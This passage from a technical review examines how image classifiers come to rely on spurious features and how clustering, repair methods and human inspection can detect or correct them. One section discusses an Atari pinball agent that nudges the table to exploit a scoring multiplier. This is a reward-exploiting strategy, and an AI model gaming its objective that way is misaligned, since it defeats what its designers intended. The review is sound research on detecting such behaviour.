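The bar reveals a strategy only if the network used it, and Delzer and Bender did not paint over the bar or add it to cancer images to find out. They had no list of which pictures contained the unplanned features and left the question for later work. Like a watermark, a large black shape may stand out in relevance scores even if the network does not rely on it. The evidence justifies trying these edits, but not calling the bar a Clever Hans strategy.

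A user who found the bar, removed the affected images and stopped searching would still have a network that relied on the hospital's tint. Running SpRAy again without those images might have revealed the tint, since the most conspicuous difference would be gone.

### Repairs with true labels and with SpRAy's labels

Delzer and Bender next used the groups to repair the networks, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's. Besides P-ClArC, they tested three methods:

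- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups on which it does badly.
- RR-ClArC, as in the tests on medical images, penalises sensitivity to the confounder's direction $v$.

*From Hope to Safety* (2023), which introduced RR-ClArC, found that it gave the best trade-off between accuracy on clean and on biased data.

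The table gives average group accuracy with true labels, then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
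| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Accuracy was lower with SpRAy's labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and the average loss was 2.8 points. That average leaves out the four sets for which SpRAy gave no usable labels, so it understates the disadvantage of depending on SpRAy.

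Individual comparisons are much less reliable. On symmetric Smiling, where SpRAy's labels were poor, using them instead of the true labels lowered RR-ClArC's accuracy from 68.7 to 57.0, as expected. On symmetric Squares, its accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8, although SpRAy's labels can't be better than the true ones and differed from them for only 3 of the 1,000 pictures. P-ClArC lost 9 points on asymmetric Squares, where 993 labels were correct. Since accuracy can move by 7 or 9 points when the labels hardly change, the 11.7-point fall on Smiling is weak evidence about the labels.

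### Choosing between repairs with two pictures

Most of this noise probably comes from how Delzer and Bender chose the final version of each repaired network. They tried many settings and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. In a group with two validation pictures, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of those two pictures therefore changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, as much as 49 pictures from a common group do.

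The more settings someone tries, the more likely it is that a bad network gets the best validation score by luck. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender varied the layer (13 choices), the class used to estimate the direction (2), the kind of estimate (2) and the way of summarising activations (3), which makes 156 combinations. Suppose all the resulting networks get only 30% of the rare pictures right. A symmetric set has four rare validation pictures, so each network has a chance of $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, of getting all four right. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 156 networks did so would be $1 - (1 - 0.3^4)^{156}$, or about 72%. A good network that gets 80% of the rare pictures right would get all four right only 41% of the time. Networks with similar settings make similar mistakes, so the real chance of a bad network getting a perfect score is lower than 72%, but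 a perfect score is still weak evidence that a network is good.

One such case occurred on Follicles. With true labels, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% on the test pictures, but changing only the kind of estimate would have given 81.1%, more than the 78.3% reached with SpRAy's labels. Luck can affect RR-ClArC even more because it has more settings and small changes to them had drastic effects. Delzer and Bender varied one of these settings, the penalty strength, from 0.1 to 10 million. They also used the validation pictures to decide when to stop retraining, sometimes after more than 200 rounds, whereas *From Hope to Safety* had retrained for a fixed 10 rounds.

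Wrong labels make the choice worse because they can inflate the rare-group score of a network that hasn't improved. In symmetric Smiling, SpRAy finds a group of 30 people who are not smiling and supposedly have an opaque watermark. This group should contribute about six validation pictures, but only one or two of them have an opaque watermark. The others have a transparent watermark, like most photos of people who are not smiling, so a network that still relies on the watermark gets them right. It could score around 80% on the supposed rare group without any improvement.

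The same labels do less damage to the direction $v$. One kind of estimate subtracts the average activations of the pictures labelled transparent from those of the pictures labelled opaque. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the true averages for people who are not smiling, and the wrongly labelled pictures are otherwise typical, SpRAy's labels give

$$v \approx \Big(\frac{6}{30} - \frac{4}{470}\Big)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) \approx 0.19\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

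The result is shorter than the true difference but points the same way, and rescaling it to length 1 removes the error. In practice the 24 false members probably share something that made SpRAy group them, which would tilt the direction. Still, SpRAy's labels were good enough to produce a successful repair, though they could not be used to identify it. Delzer and Bender found that one of their 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC networks for Smiling would have done about as well on the test pictures as the best one trained with true labels.

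For Follicles with SpRAy's labels, validation accuracy had no visible relation to test accuracy, and the final RR-ClArC network was less accurate than the unrepaired one (68.8% against 72.5%). The test results for this dataset are also imprecise, because the test set holds only a tenth of the pictures. Its smallest group has about 12 pictures, so each one changes the average accuracy by 2 points.

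These results don't include repeated runs, which would have shown the size of the noise directly, but a second paper on the same five datasets gives a rough idea of it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report that DFR with true labels reaches 73.3% on Follicles and 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17, while Delzer and Bender report 82.7% and 63.2%. Differences in the set-up may explain some of these gaps, but the gaps are as large as most of the differences between results with true labels and results with SpRAy's labels.

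### Other ways to find or fill the rare groups

Like SpRAy, *ExMap* (2024) finds groups by clustering heatmaps, either within each class or across the whole dataset. It then passes the cluster numbers to DFR or another repair method in place of true group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore go too far in writing that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand. Because both methods start from heatmaps, ExMap may share some of SpRAy's weaknesses.

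Two methods from 2026 look instead for pictures that are difficult for a network or that it handles in an unstable way. Both use Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged 462 training pictures, of which 169 belonged to the rare groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Its recall was therefore 70.4% and its precision 36.6%, against 60% and 20% for SpRAy's worst group in symmetric Smiling. The rare groups in Waterbirds had 184 and 56 pictures instead of 10, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts pictures into branches, and one branch captured 82.2% of the landbirds on water, averaged over five random seeds. A person can use such groups to see which pictures are unusual for the network, but not which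 feature it used on them.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), Bender and colleagues' method, does not use groups. For each picture, a generative model makes a copy with a small, realistic change that reverses the network's answer. A teacher, either a person or another network, then decides whether the true label has changed too. If the altered photo has a bolder watermark but the person is still not smiling, the teacher rejects the network's new answer, and CFKD adds the photo to the training data with the label "not smiling". Many of these added copies belong to the rare groups, so those groups grow.

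CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of Delzer and Bender's nine sets. It reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares and 87.2% on asymmetric Blond, where no other method passed 79%. It did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging an altered tissue image requires a pathologist's knowledge.

This success should be discounted somewhat because the teacher in these tests was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. It had learned from many examples of the combinations that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender also helped develop CFKD, and its results on the four symmetric sets and Follicles are identical in both papers, so they probably come from the same runs rather than a replication. Bender and colleagues showed that the teacher's judgment matters, since the Squares network's accuracy fell to chance when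 the teacher answered at random. A human teacher improved the network, but they tested this only on Squares, where anyone can see whether the red square has changed.

With CFKD, a person judges whether a strategy is undesirable by saying whether one altered picture still deserves its old label, without having to work out what a group of pictures has in common or name the feature. The answer still depends on what the person accepts as evidence for the label. If they accepted larger size as evidence of a growing follicle, CFKD would leave the network's reliance on size unchanged.

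## Four strategies whose label is disputed

Two people can agree on which feature a classifier uses and still disagree about whether using it is a fault. For example, Delzer and Bender treat a follicle's size as a confounder, while fertility clinics measure follicles to decide when to start the next step of treatment. To isolate this disagreement, suppose that a cluster contains a single strategy and that a person has named its feature correctly. That person still needs a standard for judging the strategy.

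### Definitions of a shortcut

Researchers often call the use of a spurious feature a *shortcut*. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, define it formally. A task maps a set of input features, $F_{\text{input}}$, to a target, such as the label "landbird" or "waterbird". Some of the input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation $c$ between an input feature $f_i$ and the target $f_j$ is spurious when

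$$c(f_i, f_j) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f_i \in F_{\text{input}} \setminus F_{\text{relevant}},$$

and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds really do spend more time on water. Others come from the way someone collected the data, as when only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature.

The definition does not specify which features belong in $F_{\text{relevant}}$, so a person has to decide which are acceptable before applying it. Steinmann and colleagues count the background of a bird photo as spurious because they want a model to use the bird's own features. They point out that if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

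Other definitions rely more on how the data behave. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call a feature spurious if it is nonessential and its link to the label tends to change when real-world data shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes a similar idea exact by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part that satisfy

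$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

In the training data, the spurious part adds information about the target $y$ that the core part lacks, but in deployment it adds none. The same feature can therefore be spurious in one deployment and not in another. This definition suits noisy targets better than photos. If the visible horse determines the label of every horse photo, a source tag adds no information even in training, so it doesn't count as spurious however heavily the classifier relies on it.

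Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, compare two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by looking at the classifier's answers. They take pairs of pictures that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$ and compute

$$S_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(X_i)=f(X_j)] - \mathbf{1}[Y(X_i)=Y(X_j)]\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier's answer and $Y$ is the true label. $S_\beta$ is the same average over pairs that agree in $\alpha$ and differ in $\beta$. If $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, then $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$, and the *shortcut bias* is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

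In the example of cats and dogs with coloured patches, let $\alpha$ be the colour and $\beta$ the animal, and suppose a network classifies by colour alone. It gives different answers for two cats with different patches, so $S_\alpha = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same answer for a cat and a dog with matching patches, so $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the bias is 1. A network that classified by animal alone would have a bias of 0.

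This number is a useful measure of how much a classifier relies on the wrong feature, but the yes-or-no version of the definition is too broad. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that if some core feature always matches the true label, every classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature.

### Four standards

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to find out why researchers object to correlations. The most common reason was that a correlation does not generalise to new data (44% of the papers), followed by its being irrelevant to the task (36%), harmful (28%) or different from how people would do the task (18%). A paper could give several reasons. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causality, although statisticians define a spurious correlation as a non-causal one.

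"Irrelevant to the task" raises the same question as $F_{\text{relevant}}$. The other reasons suggest four standards for answering it:

- *Causal*: a strategy is undesirable if its feature has no causal link to the label.
- *Robustness*: it is undesirable if accuracy falls when the correlation breaks.
- *Norms*: it is undesirable if using the feature breaks a rule or a social norm, including a norm against harming people.
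- *Acceptance*: it is undesirable if people would not accept the feature as a reason for the answer.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, measure the causal link between an attribute $a$ and a label as

$$TE_a = P(y=1 \mid do(a)=1) - P(y=1 \mid do(a)=0),$$

where $do(a)=1$ means that someone adds the attribute and leaves everything else alone. Pasting a source tag into a photo doesn't put a horse there, so the tag's effect on the correct label is zero.

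The standards can conflict even in simple cases. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Predicting one from the other fails the causal standard because neither causes the other, but passes the robustness standard because the correlation is stable enough. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because those groups attract abuse. That correlation is also stable, but a classifier that relies on it will penalise innocent mentions of the groups, which violates a norm.

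Two of the standards also need more detail before anyone can apply them. The robustness standard needs a list of the changes in the data that matter, because no correlation survives every possible change. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely give such a list. The acceptance standard needs to specify whose opinion counts. Most psychology experiments recruit people from Western, educated societies, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. In medicine, developers may even want a program to use signs that doctors miss.

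### Nudging the pinball table

The neural network that plays Atari pinball nudges the table instead of using the flippers, and it scores better than people do. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that it moves the ball over a scoring switch four times to activate a multiplier, then nudges the ball back and forth over the switch indefinitely. After long training, the heatmaps were concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches.

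The program doesn't predict a label, so the causal standard has to apply to the score instead. Nudging clearly meets this standard, because it moves the ball and the ball sets off the switch. Robustness depends on where the program plays. The strategy would probably fail on a physical machine, and the researchers mention that an update to the video game could also prevent excessive nudging.

The strategy is harder to judge by norms and acceptance. Staying below the tilt threshold breaks no rule in the software. Lapuschkin and colleagues say people would consider the strategy cheating and social norms might penalise it. But the game's designers must have meant to allow some nudging, or they would not have needed a threshold.

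The same researchers admire a comparable discovery in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A network learned to dig tunnels at the corners, which they call strategic behaviour and a very efficient strategy that human players also use. Both networks found a high-scoring method that the software permits, and an update could block either one. The different verdicts therefore seem to rest mainly on whether the method is accepted.

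### Hurdles as evidence of a horse

The analysis that found the Fisher vector classifier's source-tag clusters also found a hurdles cluster. Horses jump over hurdles, so the correlation between the two, unlike the one with the tag, exists outside the dataset. Relying on hurdles still fails the causal standard, because a picture of a hurdle in an empty meadow isn't a picture of a horse.

The strategy would probably also fail the robustness standard on photos of grazing horses or human hurdlers. It might work well in a collection that contains only photos of riding competitions. Both predictions are untested.

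No rule forbids a classifier from using hurdles as evidence. People might accept a hurdle as a supporting reason, for example when identifying a blurred animal in mid-jump, but probably not as the only reason. *Reactive Model Correction* nonetheless groups hurdles with watermarks as something a network should not rely on.

### Judging a follicle by its size

In the Follicles data, 776 of the 931 primordial follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. A program that measured only size would classify 1,235 of the 1,507 images (82%) correctly, but it would misclassify all 155 large primordial follicles and all 117 small growing ones. On a test set with equal numbers in the four groups, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

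Delzer and Bender say that size "is not a valid criterion". They classify a follicle as primordial if a single ring of cells surrounds the egg, and as growing if there are additional cells or rings. Other laboratories use different criteria. *Use of a Small Animal Radiation Research Platform (SARRP) facilitates analysis*, a study of radiation damage in mouse ovaries, also considers the shape of the cells. A primordial follicle has flat cells, while a follicle with one complete layer of cube-shaped cells already counts as growing.

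*The Natural Carotenoid Crocetin and the Synthetic Tellurium Compound AS101*, a study of drug damage to the ovary, uses size in its staging scheme. It defines a primordial follicle as having an egg less than 20 micrometres across and at most 20 surrounding cells on its largest cross-section. These schemes may not fit Delzer and Bender's rat tissue exactly. But if egg diameter helps define the stage, size can't be entirely irrelevant, and the causal standard gives a different answer under each scheme.

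The correlation between size and stage will probably persist in ordinary tissue, because follicles grow as they mature. It could weaken if a laboratory used a different magnification or sampled more follicles whose size doesn't match their stage. Delzer and Bender's network already did badly on its worst group, so its accuracy depends on how common those follicles are.

Follicle size is the accepted measure in fertility treatment. Doctors stimulate the ovaries, measure the follicles by ultrasound, and decide when to give a drug that matures the eggs. Many clinics wait for two or three follicles larger than 17 or 18 millimetres. Hanassab, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence to identify follicles that optimize clinical outcomes*, analysed 14,140 treatment cycles in which staff had graded the eggs. Follicles of 13 to 18 millimetres contributed most to the number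 of mature eggs later collected. Predictions based on follicle sizes were wrong by an average of 3.60 eggs, compared with 3.92 for those based only on the number of follicles.

These follicles are millimetres wide and at a much later stage than most of those biologists sort under a microscope, so the result doesn't show that size is a valid criterion for Delzer and Bender's task. But it is a reason to specify which decision depends on the answer before calling "judging a follicle's maturity by its size" undesirable.

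### Classifying a picture from 5% of its pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest parts of a picture that are enough for a network to give the same answer. For the 32 × 32 pictures in CIFAR-10, they masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose masking lowered the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) remained. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

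| Network and input | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, full pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| New network trained on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New network trained on a random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of these fragments got 19.2% right on average. Guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% right when they see the full pictures. The strategy therefore fails the acceptance standard.

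Inception v3, a larger network trained on ImageNet, reached 90% confidence from an average of 9% of a picture's pixels. These pixels were often near the edges. For a pizza they showed mainly the plate and the table, for a panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky.

Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments are "valid statistical patterns" in the datasets, because new networks can learn from them and then do well on test fragments. This evidence is weaker than the accuracies make it seem. A network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep so that it would stay confident in its own prediction. The positions of those pixels may therefore reveal the prediction, and a new network could learn to infer it from them. A random 5% of pixels doesn't contain this information, and accuracy on it is only about half.

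The experiment also shows what is enough for the network to give an answer, but the network may use more than that when given the whole picture. The fragments are specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments correctly.

The causal standard is easy to apply to the sky behind a traffic light, which has no effect on the correct label, but much harder to apply to 51 scattered pixels. Repainting those pixels would rarely change what the picture shows, but the same is true of 51 pixels of a horse's head. The standard would therefore reject almost any small fragment, including one that shows the object.

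The evidence on robustness is mixed as well. The ordinary ResNet18 scored 75.1% on pictures with added noise, blur and other damage, and the version trained on fragments scored 75.3%, so relying on fragments did no extra harm. But when the researchers randomly removed a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the network needed larger fragments and scored 80.4% on damaged pictures. This could be because depending on a few pixels makes a network fragile, or because removing pixels gave the network practice with damaged pictures.

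### Where the standards disagree

The table applies the standards to all four strategies. "Fails" means that the standard counts the strategy as undesirable.

| Strategy | Causal | Robustness | Norms | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging the pinball table | Passes | Passes in the original game, probably fails on a physical machine | Passes the game's rules, may break a social norm | Disputed |
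| Recognising horses by hurdles | Fails | Probably fails outside riding competitions | Passes | Disputed, weak as the only reason |
| Judging a follicle's stage by its size | Depends on the staging scheme | Fails when the exceptions are common | Depends on the laboratory's protocol | Disputed for staging, accepted in fertility treatment |
| Classifying from pixel fragments | Fails for backgrounds, unclear for scattered pixels | Unclear | Passes | Fails |

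Another reader could reasonably judge several of these cases differently. The acceptance column is the least certain. Only the fragment study tested people, and it tested whether they could classify the fragments, not whether they would accept the fragments as reasons for a classification.

### The case for labelling strategies

Disagreement about these four strategies doesn't make every label arbitrary. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that technicians had placed on patients and that showed up in the corner of their chest X-rays. The token has no effect on the disease, so the strategy fails the causal standard. The token's position varies from hospital to hospital, so the strategy is also likely to fail the robustness standard. A doctor would not diagnose from the token, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. When all four standards agree, a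 developer can call the strategy undesirable without deciding which standard is best.

Repairing a classifier also requires deciding which strategies are undesirable. DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC methods require someone to sort pictures by the value of the confounder, which means first deciding what the confounder is. *Reactive Model Correction* proposes, as one option, switching on a repair whenever a picture falls into a PCX cluster that someone has already marked as undesirable. Even CFKD, which needs no group labels, depends on a teacher's judgment. A developer who refuses to judge any strategy leaves the classifier unchanged and so, in practice, approves all of its strategies.

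### The case against fixed labels

Bell and Wang argue that whether a correlation is acceptable depends on the relationship between the data and what a researcher expects. They illustrate this with an ImageNet photo of a person holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a label for the fish but none for an angler or a person, so only the fish counts as relevant. If the task were to recognise anglers, the hands and the proud pose would be relevant, even though the photo is the same.

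A feature can also be valid for one class and spurious for another within the same classifier. *Reactive Model Correction* uses the example of stripes, which are good evidence for a zebra but a shortcut for a horse. A network may represent striped hurdles and striped animals in similar directions, so suppressing hurdles everywhere could make it worse at telling zebras from horses. This example is only an illustration, but the paper measured related overlaps in a ResNet18 by comparing each estimated artefact direction with the change in activations caused by adding the artefact. With the better of two estimation methods and ordinary training pictures, the cosine similarity was 0.56 for a green box in pictures of artificial birds and 0.47 for light reflections on skin photos, so much of each estimated direction represented something else.

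Even a correctly described strategy can combine good and bad features. The network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padded border also used the aeroplane, and cats in cartons appear together with real cartons. In the toy network, a photo with a saddle activation of 4 and a tag activation of 3 gets a horse score of 17, with 8 from the saddle and 9 from the tag. Calling the whole strategy undesirable would also label the use of the saddle undesirable, although the saddle gives a score of 8 without the tag.

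### Labels with a stated use and a degree

Tying each label to a use answers the first of these objections. The label "Size is undesirable for staging follicles in tissue sections, because our protocol goes by cell layers" does not conflict with a clinic's use of size in fertility treatment. Such a label can also include the changes in the data that the classifier must withstand. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let parties with different interests, including developers and users, define the tests for this. But a label for one use is little help in judging another, so someone has to review it whenever the use changes.

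Labels can specify a class too. *Reactive Model Correction* gives each artefact $c$ a set of classes $\mathcal{R}_c$ for which it is a problem, then removes only the artefacts in

$$r(x) = \big\{c : \operatorname*{argmax}_d f^{(d)}(x) \in \mathcal{R}_c\big\}.$$

If hurdles are a problem only for "horse", the repair does not apply to pictures that the network first labels "zebra", which protects the zebras it already recognises. A zebra first labelled "horse" would still lose some of the evidence from its stripes, which could make the mistake permanent.

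When a strategy mixes features, a person can judge each feature separately and reject the tag without rejecting the saddle. This is more precise than giving the whole cluster one label, but it can miss features that mislead a network mainly in combination, like those in the "ox" pictures.

Kumar and colleagues reject the strict division into spurious and valid attributes and use degrees instead. Their training method penalises the gap between an attribute's effect on the classifier's answer and its estimated effect on the true label:

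$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x_a) - f(x_{a'}) - TE_a\big)^2\Big],$$

where $x_a$ and $x_{a'}$ are versions of an input with different values of the attribute. Suppose a follicle's size has an estimated effect of 0.1 on the label "growing", but changing the size moves the classifier's probability by 0.6. The penalty is $(0.6 - 0.1)^2 = 0.25$, and it disappears when the classifier's reliance falls to 0.1. Labelling size "spurious" would push the reliance to zero, while labelling it "valid" would leave it at 0.6.

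With degrees, mistakes do less harm, because a small error in the estimate changes the penalty only slightly. For a simple linear classifier with separate inputs for causal and spurious attributes, Kumar and colleagues proved that the estimates only have to rank the attributes correctly. Their method needs a list of attributes and their values in the training data, and no such list exists for scattered pixels. It also applies only the causal standard. If a norm forbids using gender in a decision, a true effect of 0.1 would not justify relying on gender at all, and a person would still have to set the limit at zero.

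## Experiments on people who inspect clusters and explanations

To label a strategy, a person has to look at a few pictures and work out which feature the classifier used. In most cases so far, the researchers did this themselves and often knew the answer in advance, as Delzer and Bender did when they drew clusters by hand. A better test would show the same SpRAy or PCX clusters to several independent people and measure how often they name the right feature and how often they agree. No such study appears to exist. The available experiments used related material, such as groups of a model's errors, heatmaps and sets of similar pictures, so they give only indirect evidence about strategy clusters.

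### Describing where an object detector fails

*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, by Johnson and colleagues, reports an experiment with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The experiment used a ResNet-18 that detects objects in everyday photos from the COCO dataset. The objects were aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. An error was a photo in which the model missed the object.

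The students saw groups of photos from three sources. The first was DOMINO, the slice discovery method described earlier, which here used image representations from CLIP. The second was PLANESPOT, which clusters the activations of the model's last hidden layer together with the model's confidence. Both return groups in which the model makes many errors. The third source, used as a control, was random samples of errors. Each source supplied four groups per object, which made 60 groups, 40 of them from the two algorithms. Each student saw 12 groups without knowing their source, and three students saw each group.

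For each object, the students first saw 40 random photos of it. They then saw the top 20 photos from each group, with the errors marked, and wrote one description of where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues checked the hypotheses on a new sample of photos. They used CLIP to find photos that might fit a description and kept up to 40 that did. If $\hat\Phi$ is this sample and $\hat D$ is a sample of 100 photos of the same object, a hypothesis counted as correct when

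$$\text{Acc}(\hat D) - \text{Acc}(\hat\Phi) > 0.2.$$

They found at least 15 fitting photos for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44. They repeated the check in two other ways. The second check compared $\hat\Phi$ with all the photos of the object, and the third also changed how CLIP searched for fitting photos.

| Source of the groups | Correct, main check | Correct, second check | Correct, third check |
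|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PLANESPOT | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| DOMINO | 73% | 53% | 89% |

DOMINO ranks first, PLANESPOT second and random errors last in all three checks, but only DOMINO's lead over random errors is statistically significant in every check (p = 0.0007 in the main one). DOMINO's lead over PLANESPOT is significant only in the third check, and PLANESPOT's 14-point lead over random errors in the main check could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The share of hypotheses counted as correct, across all three sources, depends a lot on the check used. It was 51% in the main check, 37% in the second and 68% in the third.

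The check may also have favoured DOMINO, because CLIP both formed DOMINO's groups and found the photos for testing the descriptions. CLIP would tend to find photos like those in the group, where the model had made many errors. PLANESPOT didn't have this possible advantage. It is closer than DOMINO to a strategy clustering method, since it uses the model's own activations, as cluster paths do.

Both algorithms look for clusters of errors, though, and a Clever Hans strategy often gives right answers. The students had to work out where the model fails, which is a different task from inspecting a cluster to identify the feature a strategy uses.

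### When a clear pattern misleads

The students also marked which of the 20 photos fitted their description. The descriptions fitted an average of 12.9 photos for DOMINO and 12.8 for PLANESPOT, compared with 8.8 for random errors, and the students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe. For the algorithms' groups, the number of photos that fitted had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relation, p = 0.60). Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions of these groups.

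Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a dataset has 200 photos of broccoli on pizza and the model misses the broccoli in 20 of them. An algorithm could return exactly those 20. The description "broccoli on pizza" would fit all 20, and the model would seem to fail on every such photo, although it is right on 90% of them.

SpRAy and PCX don't select errors, so they shouldn't mislead people in this way. But the pictures in a strategy cluster can share a feature that the classifier doesn't use, such as the grass in horse photos. A description of the strategy can therefore fit every picture in the cluster and still be wrong.

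The students often described the same group differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the algorithms' 40 groups. Two of the three agreed on 18 groups, and all three differed on the other 12. Overall, 48 of the 120 pairs of descriptions of the same group matched (40%).

Even the 40% figure depends on a lenient rule, which counted a pair if either of two annotators judged the descriptions equivalent. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs counted this way. Counting only the pairs that both accepted lowers the figure to 26 out of 120, or 22%.

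Part of the disagreement probably came from the instructions. In a pilot study, people who could write freely often described two kinds of photo at once, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. The main study allowed only one description, so two students could describe different kinds of photo in the same group and both be right. People might also agree more on whether to reject a feature than on how to describe it. If one person calls a feature "text in the corner" and another calls it "a watermark", both would probably reject it.

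### People who were told what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice a spurious feature that nobody has mentioned to them. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class, $j$. To confirm that a classifier $f$ had come to rely on the feature, they added it to pictures that the classifier had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

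$$\text{SC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{with feature}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

This test repeats the earlier one, which pasted a source tag onto a picture of a sports car, but uses many pictures. The researchers called a classifier spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

They then asked 200 people to assess classifiers that recognise dog breeds. About a quarter of these people worked in machine learning as researchers or practitioners, and about half had little or no familiarity with it. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

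- SmoothGrad makes a heatmap by averaging over noisy copies of the picture.
- TCAV, the concept activation method, measures how sensitive the score for a class is to a concept that someone has defined with example pictures.
- Influence functions find the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, spurious classifier | Told, normal classifier | Told, spurious classifier |
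|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among the people who had not been told about possible spurious features, no group rejected the spurious classifier. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have made their users a little more cautious, since those groups gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 3 and the normal one a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who understood that the classifier was reading a tag should have rated it lower. Among the people who knew about possible spurious features, only those who used TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible features, such as the tag and the stripes.

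TCAV can only measure a concept that someone has already defined, so a person must suspect a problem before TCAV can confirm it. Clustering is supposed to show people what to suspect. The experiment didn't include a method that clusters predictions, so it doesn't show whether clusters would have helped the people who hadn't been told about the artefact. It does give a reason to discount successes by researchers who already knew about the artefact.

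The heatmaps may explain why SmoothGrad helped so little. Adebayo and colleagues measured how visually similar they were to an ideal heatmap, in which all the relevance lies on the planted feature. Identical images score 1. When dog pictures contained the tag, SmoothGrad's heatmaps scored 0.76 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 for normal classifiers. With plain gradients, the normal classifiers scored higher (0.76 against 0.71). Seeing the tag highlighted was therefore almost no evidence that the classifier used it.

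This agrees with the earlier experiment in which watermarks stood out in heatmaps of networks that had not learned to use them. By contrast, heatmaps of dog classifiers that relied on the blurred background scored only 0.29 to 0.35, so they hardly highlighted it.

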